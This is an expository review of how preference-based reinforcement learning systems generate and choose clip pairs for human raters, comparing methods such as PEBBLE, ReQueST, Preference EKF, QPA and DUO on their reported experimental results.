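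With 60 answers on a simple maze, MoP-RL reached the goal in all 16 test attempts after 30 training episodes. PEBBLE reached it in 6% of attempts after 50 episodes, 81% after 100 and 100% after 200. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 episodes to learn its dynamics model, while PEBBLE had used 150 to explore. In total, MoP-RL needed about three times as many episodes, so it saves experience only if the same dynamics model is used for several users or tasks.

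The result was more favourable to MoP-RL when the agent's input was an image of the maze. With 1,000 answers, it succeeded in 25% of attempts, or 69% when it also started from ten demonstrations. PEBBLE never succeeded, even with nearly three times as much experience in total. These comparisons change the whole learning algorithm as well as the source of the queries, so they don't show how much the imagined clips contributed.

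The simulated teacher also made no mistakes and skipped pairs with similar rewards. The experiments therefore don't test the claim that people give better answers when the pool includes the planner's early, rejected plans.

### Acting in order to learn more

A planner can also change what the agent really does. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the agent plan towards behaviour that is promising but poorly understood, carry it out, and then cut queries from the recording. The planner looks for the action sequence with the highest value of

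$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu_r+\lambda_r\sigma_r+\lambda_d\sigma_d\big)+\gamma^H\big(\mu_q+\lambda_q\sigma_q\big)$$

The system keeps ensembles of three kinds of model. For each step, μ_r is the average predicted reward, σ_r measures how much the reward models' predictions differ, and σ_d measures how much the dynamics models' predictions of what happens next differ. The last bracket does the same for the reward expected after the plan ends at step H, 7 or 11 steps ahead. The λ terms weight the uncertainty, and γ is slightly below 1 so that later steps count for less.

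An ordinary planner ignores an action with a mediocre predicted reward, even if the prediction is little more than a guess. With these bonuses, the agent tries the action, and raters can then judge the result. Unlike in MoP-RL, the raters see only what the agent actually did. Once the budget of answers runs out, the agent stops planning this way and follows a policy it has learned in the meantime.

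Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, with 500 to 10,000 answers from a simulated teacher. They averaged the success rate over the whole of training, so faster learning raises the score. UBP2 scored 76.1%. The same planner without its uncertainty bonuses or its own rule for picking pairs scored 62.6%, and two earlier methods without planning scored about 61%.

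The researchers also switched the parts off one by one, which roughly separates the effect of query generation from that of query selection. With the bonuses but without the pair-picking rule, the score was 69.3%, so about half of the gain came from better experience and half from choosing better pairs.

Removing only the bonus for uncertain rewards hardly changed the score (75.5%), but removing the bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered it to 69.8%. The agent apparently gained more from trying actions with unpredictable results than from trying behaviour that its reward models disagreed about. These comparisons used five runs per task, and results on some of the harder tasks varied widely, so exactly how much each bonus contributed is uncertain.

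The method also did less well from camera images. In Cheetah Run, a running task, a method without planning beat it.

### Designing behaviour from scratch

All of these methods depend on where the agent goes or what its planner happens to consider. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead treat the query itself as something to optimise. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model of the environment on recorded experience. It then adjusts an imagined trajectory τ, step by step, to increase

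$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where J measures how useful the trajectory would be as a query and p is how likely it is according to the generative model. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic, while λ = 0 allows almost anything. ReQueST uses four versions of J, which led to quite different clips in a car-racing game:

| What J favours | Purpose | Typical clip in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between reward models | Settle what the reward model is unsure about | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
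| High predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours | Drives along the road and takes a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe behaviour | Leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Distance from earlier queries | Cover more of the possible behaviours | Stands still |

A user labels each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and the system refits the reward models and designs new queries. The experiments used these labels instead of pairwise comparisons, though Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons would also work in principle.

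The clearest example in the ReQueST experiments is a square map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent starts in the lower left, near the goal, and rarely gets as far as the trap in the upper right. In the test, it starts in the upper right and has to go around the trap. In a few demonstrations, the goal lay up and to the right of the start, so the first reward model predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. ReQueST's early high-reward queries were therefore in the far corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. Later queries revealed the trap and its edges.

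The final agent never entered the trap. Agents trained only on labels from real movement crashed in 75% of test runs and never reached the goal. The researchers had designed the map to produce this failure, so the result shows that synthesis can help but not how often it is needed. In Car Racing, where training and test conditions were alike, ReQueST also beat methods limited to real driving, and removing the low-reward queries reduced its performance the most.

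Rahtz and colleagues later tried ReQueST with real people in the apple game, where falling off the edge of the arena counted as unsafe. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the game while trying not to fall, and the researchers trained a simulator on the recordings. Contractors then spent 10 hours in total watching clips from the simulator and drawing a curve of how good each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 came from actions optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

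The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error with the true reward ate all three, but fell more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. This shows that people can give useful feedback on generated clips, but we can't tell how much the 200 optimised clips added because the study has no comparison without them.

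### When the behaviour never happened

The map with the trap also shows that a query can be useful even if the agent could never make the move it depicts. The agent can move at most 0.01 of the map's width in a step, but each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map. This did no harm because the simulated user only had to check whether that point lay in the goal or the trap.

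Rating is harder for a person watching a video. In Car Racing, freely optimised trajectories were incomprehensible even with a large λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real frame and let the dynamics model generate the rest. This setting was the most realistic and gave the best results.

A simulator can also produce a convincing clip of something that can't happen. If it lets a car take a bend too fast without skidding, a rater will reasonably approve of the clip. Some realistic behaviour is not worth asking raters about, because no agent trained on a reasonable reward would come near it. The trap is worth asking about, since the agent avoids it only because somebody labelled it.

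A learned simulator also can't be relied on to show dangers that its training data contained no hint of. In the apple game, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall or other unsafe event and repeated the whole process. The agent was about as safe as before, and the remaining recordings still showed it close to the edge. They contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. There are almost no intermediate states between a safe cup and a broken one, so recordings of careful behavior contain no near misses to learn from.

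### How long a segment should be

Whatever the source, researchers have to decide how much of the behaviour to show. Christiano and colleagues tried single frames as well as clips of different lengths. The single frames worked much worse than clips and saved little time, since people judged a clip of a second or two almost as fast.

PEBBLE gave a similar result on Quadruped-walk, where longer segments worked better than single steps. Lee and colleagues attributed this to the extra context, but their simulated teacher uses the true reward of each step, so it can answer correctly without context. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from what the reward model can learn from each answer. For example, one answer about a 50-step segment constrains the scores of many steps at once.

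Segment length also affects which preference model works. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* includes a proof that the usual summed-reward model can fail to identify the reward when every segment is a single step, even with unlimited answers, because single steps don't reveal how much less a rater values later rewards.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for a reward of 2, and the rater values a reward that comes one step later at γ times its size. Waiting is better if γ is more than 0.5. A rater who compares single steps by their reward will rank the step worth 2 above the step worth 1 whatever γ is. With two-step segments, the rater compares a return of 1 with a return of 2γ, so the rater's answer depends on γ.

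A rater who judges by regret reveals γ even in single steps. If γ is 0.9, waiting one step for a reward of 2 is worth 1.8, so taking a reward of 1 now has a regret of 0.8. If γ is 0.3, waiting is worth 0.6, so taking the 1 has no regret.

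## How are pairs picked, and does it beat picking at random?

Once the clips exist, a program has to decide which pairs to show. Ideally, it would choose the pair whose answer would improve the trained agent most, a criterion called the expected value of information. But as Lee and colleagues point out in *PEBBLE*, nobody can compute this value, because it depends on everything the agent might do after training on the updated reward model. Designers therefore use substitutes they can compute in advance, most of which measure how unsure the reward model is about the answer.

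### Six ways to fill a batch

Most systems collect answers in batches. In the *B-Pref* tests on Quadruped, for example, Lee and colleagues let the agent train for 30,000 steps between batches of 100 or 200 pairs. The simplest way to fill a batch is uniform sampling, which takes random pairs of segments from the stored experience. The other rules draw a larger random set of candidate pairs (ten times larger in the 2017 system) and then choose the batch from that set.

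| Rule | How it chooses among the candidate pairs |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Takes pairs at random |
| Ensemble disagreement | Computes each reward model's prediction for a pair, and takes the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance |
| Entropy | Computes one model's prediction for a pair, and takes the pairs closest to 50% |
| Information gain | Takes the pairs whose answers should reveal most about which reward model is right |
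| Coverage | Starts with one pair, then keeps adding the candidate that is furthest from its nearest chosen pair |
| Hybrid | Keeps the most uncertain candidates, by disagreement or entropy, then applies the coverage rule to those |

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits. If the model gives the first clip a probability p of winning, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

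This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99.

Information gain needs several models. Suppose M models predict p₁ to p_M for a pair, with an average of p̄. The expected gain from asking about it is

$$\text{gain}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if we knew which model was right. The difference is the part that comes from not knowing the right model, which is the part an answer can reduce.

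Coverage picks pairs that are far from those already chosen, without using the reward model. In *B-Pref*, the program joins the states of both clips in a pair into one long list of numbers and measures the straight-line distance between lists. Suppose each list were a single number and the candidates were 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10. If the batch starts with 0, the rule adds 10, the furthest candidate. It then adds 2, which is 2 away from its nearest chosen number, while 1 and 9 are each only 1 away from theirs. The batch spreads over the whole pool, but it may include pairs whose answers the reward model already predicts correctly.

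### Four pairs, four different scores

The rules can rank the same pairs quite differently. The table below gives the scores of four pairs, computed with an ensemble of three reward models. Pairs A and B are from the first section.

| Pair | Three predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
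| C | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.01, 0.01, 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.034 | 0.21 |

Entropy gives A, B and C the same score, so a rule based on it is as likely to query A as B. Disagreement and information gain both rank B first and A last. Disagreement ranks C above D because the predictions for C are a little more spread out. Information gain ranks D above C because two of the models predict with near certainty that the second clip in D will win. If the three models were equally plausible before the query and the rater picks the first clip in D, the probability that the third model is right rises to 0.40/0.42, or 95%. After either answer about C, all three models remain plausible, with probabilities of about 17%, 33% and 50%.

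### Too little data, or a rater who can't decide

An average prediction of 50% can have two causes. The reward model may have seen too little data to predict the rater's preference (epistemic uncertainty), which more answers can fix. Or the rater may have no clear preference (aleatoric uncertainty), in which case even a perfect model would predict close to 50%. In pair A, all three models predict about 50%, which suggests that the rater is undecided. In pair B, the models predict different answers, which suggests a lack of data.

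*Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which introduced information gain for learning robot rewards, describes its two terms in much the same way, as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say and the person's own uncertainty. Questions score high when the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily. Two nearly identical clips score badly, as they did on Fisher information, but they score among the best on entropy.

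Some evidence from real people suggests that this helps. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared information gain with volume removal, an older rule that picks the question whose answer should rule out the most reward functions. With simulated users, information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and to faster learning. Learning was also faster with human participants, who each answered 15 questions picked by either rule, in two simulations and with a physical robot. But the study compared two active rules, so it doesn't show whether either beats a random choice.

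Both disagreement and information gain can also mislead. Ensemble members can agree without having learned the right answer, because they share the same design and mostly the same data. Networks that start out with small outputs will all predict about 50% before they have learned anything. The second term in information gain comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, not from measurements of the rater. The formula predicts hesitation when two returns are close and near-certainty when they are far apart, regardless of how sure the rater actually is.

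### Mixed results from 2017 to 2023

Christiano and colleagues tested their disagreement rule by replacing it with random choice and keeping everything else the same, including training the agent on the ensemble's average. A perfect simulated teacher gave 700 answers in each robot task and about 5,500 in each Atari game, and they averaged results over five runs per robot task and three per game. In some tasks, the agent did worse with the disagreement rule than with random choice. They call the rule a "crude approximation" and name the expected value of information as the better target for future work.

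With three or five runs per task, random choice would sometimes come out ahead by chance, so the harm may not be real. But the test doesn't show a dependable benefit either. A year later, some of the same researchers dropped the rule. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* covers nine games with up to 6,800 answers each, and uses randomly selected clips throughout. They wrote that selecting by disagreement had not improved on uniform sampling, and that running an ensemble had slowed the reward model's updates.

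The first clearly positive results came in 2021. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues compared uniform sampling with two uncertainty-based rules, disagreement and entropy, over ten runs. Both rules helped on Quadruped and the harder manipulation tasks, but made no real difference on easier tasks such as Walker and Cheetah.

*B-Pref* made a wider comparison the same year, again over ten runs, but only on Quadruped. Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE either 1,000 or 2,000 answers and compared the agent's true return with that of an agent trained on the true reward. Disagreement and entropy beat all the other rules, including the hybrids. The coverage rules were no better than uniform sampling and took longer to run.

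Lee and colleagues also found that, with 2,000 queries, the Equal teacher declared more ties when the uncertainty rules picked the pairs. The other rules therefore collected more answers that named a winner, but their agents still did worse. The researchers suggest that uncertain pairs are informative enough to make up for the ties.

This makes sense for disagreement. If three models predict 10%, 50% and 90% and the answer is a tie, the first and last model are both wrong, and fitting the tie pulls them towards the middle. For a single model that already predicted 50%, a tie is exactly what it expected, and the correction is zero. So it is a little surprising that entropy did well too. (The other members of PEBBLE's ensemble could still learn from such a tie.)

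*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) trains robot arms with a twentieth of PEBBLE's feedback. Here too, picking pairs by disagreement helped in some tasks, most clearly in opening a drawer, and made no difference in others.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used a fixed dataset, so the choice of pairs could not affect which behaviour was available. It compared picking pairs at random with picking them by disagreement or information gain, each computed from either an ensemble or dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to get varying predictions. In two maze tasks, ensemble disagreement did best. In the simpler maze, answers on 5 initial pairs and 10 pairs chosen by disagreement were enough to train an agent that came close to one trained with the true reward for a million steps of data.

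### LEMUR: a modest gain from entropy

Recent work has not settled whether choosing pairs by a rule beats picking them at random. The rule in UBP2, the planning method from the previous section, helped, at least with a simulated teacher. For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that random selection is difficult to improve on.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for several teachers who want different things. In MO-Cheetah, a version of the Cheetah task, one scripted teacher prefers fast running and the other prefers a slow gait that saves energy. The system fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers and trains six policies that balance speed and energy use differently. By default, it picks pairs at random.

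Adikari and colleagues tested whether uniform sampling loses anything by comparing it with an entropy rule that scored ten candidate pairs for every one it kept. Over five runs, the entropy rule stayed slightly ahead on both teachers' true returns. The researchers kept uniform sampling, concluding that it gets most of the achievable return without the extra computation.

A companion test varied segment length while keeping the number of queries at 300 per teacher. Agents trained on single steps or 35-step segments learned faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 training steps. Agents trained on 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving. This difference was larger than the one between entropy and uniform sampling, so Adikari and colleagues argue that, for a fixed number of queries, how much behaviour each query covers matters more than which segments it shows.

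That conclusion might not hold if viewing time were fixed, since longer clips take longer to watch. The test also compares a drastic change in clip length with a fairly mild form of selection. A pool of a hundred candidates per query might have widened the gap between the two sampling rules, or it might have filled the batch with near-copies of the same uncertain moment.

### Preference EKF: better uncertainty, little gain from using it

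If selection often fails because a handful of networks estimates the reward model's uncertainty poorly, a better estimate should help. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, published in September 2026 by Yutai Zhou and Erdem Bıyık of the University of Southern California, comes closest to testing this directly.

The Preference EKF method uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking quantities such as a rocket's position from noisy measurements. Here the filter tracks the reward model's weights, and each answer is a noisy measurement of them. The filter keeps a best estimate of the weights and a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are correlated.

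Even a small network makes this table unwieldy. The one in these experiments has two hidden layers of 64 units, with more than 4,000 weights between those layers alone, so its table would have over 16 million entries. Zhou and Bıyık therefore let the weights vary only in 200 directions, which shrinks the table to 40,000 entries:

$$\theta = Az+\theta_*$$

Here θ stands for all the weights of the network, θ_* is a fixed starting point, z is a list of 200 adjustable numbers, and A translates changes in z into changes in the weights. The method works as follows:

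1. It fits the network to 8 initial answers and saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way. The last set of weights becomes θ_*.
2. It finds the directions in which the snapshots vary most and builds A from them.
3. It draws 100 versions of z from its current belief, turns each into a complete reward model, and uses their predictions to find the pair with the highest information gain.
4. It asks about that pair and updates the belief. An unexpected answer shifts the estimate further than an expected one, mostly in the directions that were uncertain and that affect this prediction.
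5. It repeats the last two steps until it has used up its 60 queries.

The covariance table summarises the earlier answers, so the method updates on only the newest one instead of refitting the network to all of them. A complete run took 12 minutes with active selection and 10 with random pairs. An ensemble took roughly five times as long.

Zhou and Bıyık compared it with four other ways of estimating uncertainty. They used 12 tasks, including walking robots, mazes and a robot hand that twirls a pen, and ran each method 12 times per task. Every query came from a pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step segments. They say in one place that the simulated teacher always prefers the higher return, but with their settings it gets roughly 5% to 15% of its answers wrong. They scored each method by how well its reward model predicted the answers to 3,000 other pairs, averaged over the course of learning,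 so methods that learn sooner score higher.

The table shows how much each method gained from picking pairs by information gain instead of at random.

| How the method estimates uncertainty | Gain over random pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (how sharply the fit worsens around one network's weights) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling many versions of the network's last layer | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
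| Preference EKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Preference EKF gained only 0.01 from active selection, which could be chance. It was still among the best methods overall because it also did well with random pairs. With active selection, it scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble with active selection, so even with random pairs it was about 0.04 ahead of that ensemble. In this experiment, changing how the reward model learned from its answers helped more than changing which answers it got.

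Among the selection rules, information gain worked best across the five methods, followed by disagreement and then entropy. When Zhou and Bıyık used disagreement or entropy, Preference EKF no longer did better than it did with random choice. On two tasks, one with the pen and one in a large maze, disagreement made it much worse. Disagreement had come first in the 2023 offline maze results, so the ranking of the rules seems to depend on details of the set-up.

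Two further results qualify these gains. Zhou and Bıyık repeated the comparison with answers that other researchers had collected from crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with active selection than with random pairs. Zhou and Bıyık suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a method designed for a single person can't represent. They also trained agents on the rewards learned from the simulated answers. The agents got similar returns regardless of which method had produced the reward model or whether its pairs were random.

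### What could explain the mixed record?

Researchers most often cite poor uncertainty estimates as the explanation, and Lee and colleagues recommend better ones in *B-Pref*. In the 2026 comparison, only the dropout result fits this explanation. Dropout has a reputation for estimating uncertainty badly, and it was the one method that gained nothing from selection on average. In a check on one walking task, Preference EKF's stated probabilities came closest to the actual frequencies, yet it gained far less from selection than the ensemble did. This may be partly because the ensemble had more room to improve, since it trailed Preference EKF by about 0.16 with random pairs.

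Active selection seems to work more reliably when there is less to learn. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) studies how one person trades off a few competing objectives. Those trade-offs take far fewer numbers to describe than a neural network. Replacing the paper's two-step selection rule with random queries clearly slowed learning and often made the results more erratic. This fits the idea that uncertainty is easier to use when a program can track it properly, though a small problem differs from a deep network in many other ways.

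The way pairs are chosen for a batch may also be part of the problem. A rule that scores each pair separately can fill a batch with pairs that the models are uncertain about for the same reason. If the models disagree about a robot falling on its back, the top 100 pairs may all show that fall, and after a few answers the rest are redundant.

The information tables from the vase example make this concrete. Suppose a batch has two pairs, and both differ by 3 units of speed and −1 unit of distance. Leaving out the factor p(1 − p), their tables add up to

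$$\begin{pmatrix}9&-3\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}9&-3\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}18&-6\\-6&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of this sum is 18 × 2 − 6 × 6 = 0, which means that some combination of the weights is still completely unknown. If the second pair differs by 1 unit of each feature instead, the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}9&-3\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

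and the determinant is 16. The second pair has much smaller differences and would score lower on its own, but it is the better addition to the batch.

Choosing a batch to make this determinant as large as possible is called D-optimal design, a term from the statistics of experiments. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases an algorithm on it. The agent gathers pairs of trajectories, without asking for feedback, until the determinant has grown by a fixed factor. The algorithm then selects the most informative comparisons from the collection, and people can answer them all at the same time.

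The experiments so far don't support the idea that redundant queries are the main problem. The hybrid rules in *B-Pref* are meant to prevent redundancy by picking a varied batch from the uncertain pairs, but they did worse than disagreement or entropy alone. That may be because straight-line distance between raw states is a bad measure of variety, and learned embeddings might be a better one. But Preference EKF selects one query at a time and updates after every answer, which rules out redundancy within a batch, and it still barely beat random choice.

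Differences between tasks are a better supported explanation, because *PEBBLE* kept the method fixed and changed only the task. When a task is easy, random pairs may already teach the reward model everything the agent needs, so a selection rule can't improve on them. But difficulty can't fully explain the results, because choosing pairs by disagreement brought no benefit on Atari games, which are hardly easier than walking. It is also easy to call a task hard after seeing that selection helped with it, and none of these studies predicted which tasks would benefit.

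The teacher's effect is harder to judge. Nearly all the comparisons with random selection used simulated teachers, many of which never made a mistake. Error-free teachers favour rules that select close calls, especially entropy. A perfect teacher has a right answer for every pair unless the returns are exactly equal, so a prediction of 50% almost always means that the model has something to learn. With people, the same prediction may mean that they can't tell either, and raters make more errors on close pairs. The crowd-worker test is the only one here that compares active with random selection on human answers, and it found no gain from any method. Its answers came from many people, so it can't separate the effect of human error from that of disagreement between workers.

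Finally, the rules may be good at reducing uncertainty that doesn't matter to the agent. All of them try to improve the reward model's predictions over a pool of clips, but the agent only needs correct rewards for the choices it faces. That would explain why Zhou and Bıyık found clear differences in prediction but hardly any in the agents' returns. *LEMUR* is an extreme case, because all its queries come from clips that the agent recorded while exploring, before it began to learn either teacher's task. The most uncertain pair in such a pool may well show something the current agent no longer does.

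## Should raters judge what the agent is doing now?

An agent keeps changing after raters have answered questions about it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons from a simulated teacher at the start of training, the reward model in their 2017 system captured only part of the true reward, and agents trained on it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

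A likely reason is that an untrained Pong agent loses many points and wins very few. Raters who judge its clips get many chances to show that losing a point is bad, but hardly any to show that winning one is good. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback while the agent learns.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

Asking raters questions throughout training doesn't help much if the clips are old. PEBBLE and many later systems are off-policy, meaning the agent learns from stored experience as well as from what it has just done. The agent therefore needs less new experience, but the store fills up with old behaviour, and the selection rule can show raters clips of it.

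Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that choosing pairs to improve the reward model as a whole wastes many answers. Pairs that should do so often lie outside the agent's visitation distribution, which describes how often it now reaches each state and action. In their example, a robot is trying to pick up blocks while its overseer answers a question about not harming people. The answer may improve the reward model, but it doesn't help the robot learn to grasp a block.

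Hu and colleagues first tested this on a flat map. The agent starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving at most 1 unit in each direction per step. The true reward for each step is minus the distance to the goal. A simulated teacher gives only eight answers, each about a pair of five-step segments. They ran PEBBLE with random pairs, pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement, and pairs from the agent's latest movements. When they plotted the chosen segments, those from the random and disagreement rules typically lay outside the area the agent was visiting. The agent learned fastest when the questions were about its latest movements.

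The same thing happened in three simulated running and walking tasks. The current policy was unlikely to take the actions in PEBBLE's queries. Limiting the queries to recent behaviour, and changing nothing else, raised the agent's return considerably.

Misalignment can't explain all the weak results for disagreement sampling, though. The 2017 system learned only from fresh behaviour, and Hu and colleagues accept that such systems don't have this problem. The 2018 Atari system also took its clips from the latest round of training, apart from an initial set. Disagreement sampling brought no dependable benefit in either system.

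### Why local accuracy can be enough

Off-policy agents of this kind use a second network, the Q-function, to estimate the total future reward that follows an action. Hu and colleagues give an upper limit on the average error of these estimates:

$$\text{error in }Q\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

Here ε is the average error of the learned reward over the steps the current agent takes, and γ is the discount factor. The last term, α, is the error the Q-function adds when it estimates future totals of the learned reward. The formula doesn't include reward errors in places the agent never visits.

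Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent visits only a tenth of a map. A reward model trained evenly across the map is off by 0.1 everywhere, while one trained locally is off by 0.02 where the agent goes and by 0.5 elsewhere. The local model's average error over the whole map is about 0.45, so the even model would do clearly better on a general accuracy test. But for the current agent, the first term of the limit is 10 with the even model and only 2 with the local one.

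The formula covers only the value of the agent's current behaviour. To improve, the agent also has to compare that behaviour with actions it rarely takes, and the learned reward can be badly wrong about those. The approach therefore depends on the agent changing gradually and on raters giving new answers before its behaviour has moved far from what they have judged.

### Recent clips and recent experience

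The method that Hu and colleagues propose, QPA, changes three things in PEBBLE:

1. It keeps the latest 10 trajectories in a separate buffer (30 or 60 in the robot-arm tasks) and picks random pairs of segments from it. It doesn't measure uncertainty, so it needs only one reward model.
2. It takes half of the experience for each training update from this buffer and half from the whole store. The Q-function therefore gets more training on the behaviour that raters have recently judged.
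3. It cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips out of each judged pair and gives them all the same answer, which increases the training data without any extra questions.

The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a later version of PEBBLE that also trains the reward model on its own confident predictions. A perfect simulated teacher answered the queries. The scores are average returns over five runs, or success rates for Drawer open.

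| Task and number of answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah run, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped walk, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid stand, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Drawer open, 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

QPA had the highest average of the three methods in all 15 combinations of task and number of answers that Hu and colleagues tested, but individual runs varied a lot. In Quadruped walk, the standard deviation was about 300 for both PEBBLE and QPA. In the three robot-arm tasks, QPA beat PEBBLE by only 5 to 7 percentage points, with standard deviations mostly around 40.

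Better questions account for only part of the gain. When the researchers added the three changes one at a time, recent queries helped on their own, but QPA also needed the mixed replay to do well. The shorter clips usually helped too. The contrast with PEBBLE is also less extreme than it sounds. The listed settings give PEBBLE a query buffer of size 100, so it seems to have chosen from its latest 100 trajectories, not its entire history.

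Performance in the walking and running tasks fell when Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store of experience. They included older experience because it could reveal good behaviour that the agent has since abandoned. They argue that a random draw finds high-reward behaviour only by luck and that the agent should explore through its own actions. QPA did worse when they removed the part of the learning algorithm that encourages varied actions.

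The buffer can also be too small. Reducing it from 10 trajectories to 5 didn't always help, perhaps because clips from so few trajectories are too similar to teach the reward model much. *PB²* (2025) argues more broadly that existing methods show raters increasingly similar pairs as training goes on, so the reward model learns from a shrinking range of behaviour.

Hu and colleagues also judged 100 pairs from Cheetah run themselves, and QPA again learned more from these answers than PEBBLE did. The human answers also corrected a flaw in the scripted reward, which counts only forward speed, so the simulated teacher preferred a clip of the cheetah moving forward while lying down to one of it standing still. Agents trained on the simulated answers sometimes rolled over, while the agent trained on human answers moved more naturally.

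### Old experience that is still relevant

An old trajectory can still show what the agent would do today, and a buffer of recent behaviour misses it. Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO* (2025), instead score every stored trajectory τ by how likely the current policy π is to take the same actions:

$$O(\tau)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

DUO draws each trajectory with a probability proportional to how far it scores above the average, and never draws one that scores below it. Suppose four trajectories score −900, −1,000, −1,000 and −1,300. The average is −1,050, so the first three are above it by 150, 50 and 50, and the fourth is below it. Their chances of being drawn are 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%.

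The system then cuts random segments from these trajectories, pairs them, and drops every pair where all the reward models predict the same winner. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. Of the four pairs in the previous section, B would come first with a gap of 0.8, followed by C with 0.5 and A with 0. The system would drop D, which came second on information gain, because all three models predict that its second clip would win.

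Finally, DUO removes redundant questions. For each pair, it lists the difference in predicted reward between the two clips at each step. It then groups pairs with similar lists and shows the rater one pair from each group. Feng and colleagues preferred this to comparing states because clips can look very different and still be equally bad, so selecting for variety in states may produce questions about many kinds of bad behaviour. But the grouping depends on the current reward model, so if that model doesn't yet capture a difference that matters to the rater, DUO may treat two useful questions as duplicates.

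Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods on three walking and running tasks and four robot-arm tasks, using a perfect simulated teacher and five runs per task. DUO usually reached the highest final performance. It fell slightly behind QPA in Cheetah run, and all the methods finished at a similar level in Door open, although DUO needed fewer answers to get there. Removing any one of its three parts (the preference for current behaviour, the uncertainty ranking or the variety filter) worsened the results. Uncertainty may therefore be more useful for picking pairs once the system has set aside behaviour the agent no longer shows.

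DUO's variety filter leaves fewer questions in each batch, so DUO spreads its answers over a longer part of training. To check whether this explained its lead, the researchers gave the other methods a similar schedule in Quadruped walk. All of them improved, but DUO stayed ahead. As in the 2017 test, the timing of the questions mattered as well as the choice of pairs.

DUO also did well with most of the imperfect teachers from *B-Pref*. With the Mistake teacher, which gives some wrong answers, it did slightly worse than QPA.

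The evidence from human raters is very thin. One person, who already knew the task, tried to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg, answering 150 questions for each method. The robot succeeded in all ten attempts after training with DUO, but hardly stood up after training with PEBBLE.

### When the guidance becomes too local

*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also chooses queries by how likely the behaviour is under the current policy. But Heo and colleagues warn that doing only this can give the agent "overly localized guidance". The networks overfit to the early answers, and the agent then overestimates how much reward it will get. Their method, PoLiCER, uses the Q-function's outputs to decide when to reset both the Q-function and the reward model. They report that it consistently beats existing methods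 on walking and robot-arm tasks.

Behaviour just beyond the agent's current range also matters. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models reliably judge behaviour like that in their training data but do worse on new behaviour. Mistakes about behaviour close to the current policy do the most damage because they directly affect the agent's next update. The paper's method therefore has the agent explore poorly covered behaviour near its current policy and mixes familiar and unfamiliar clips in the queries.

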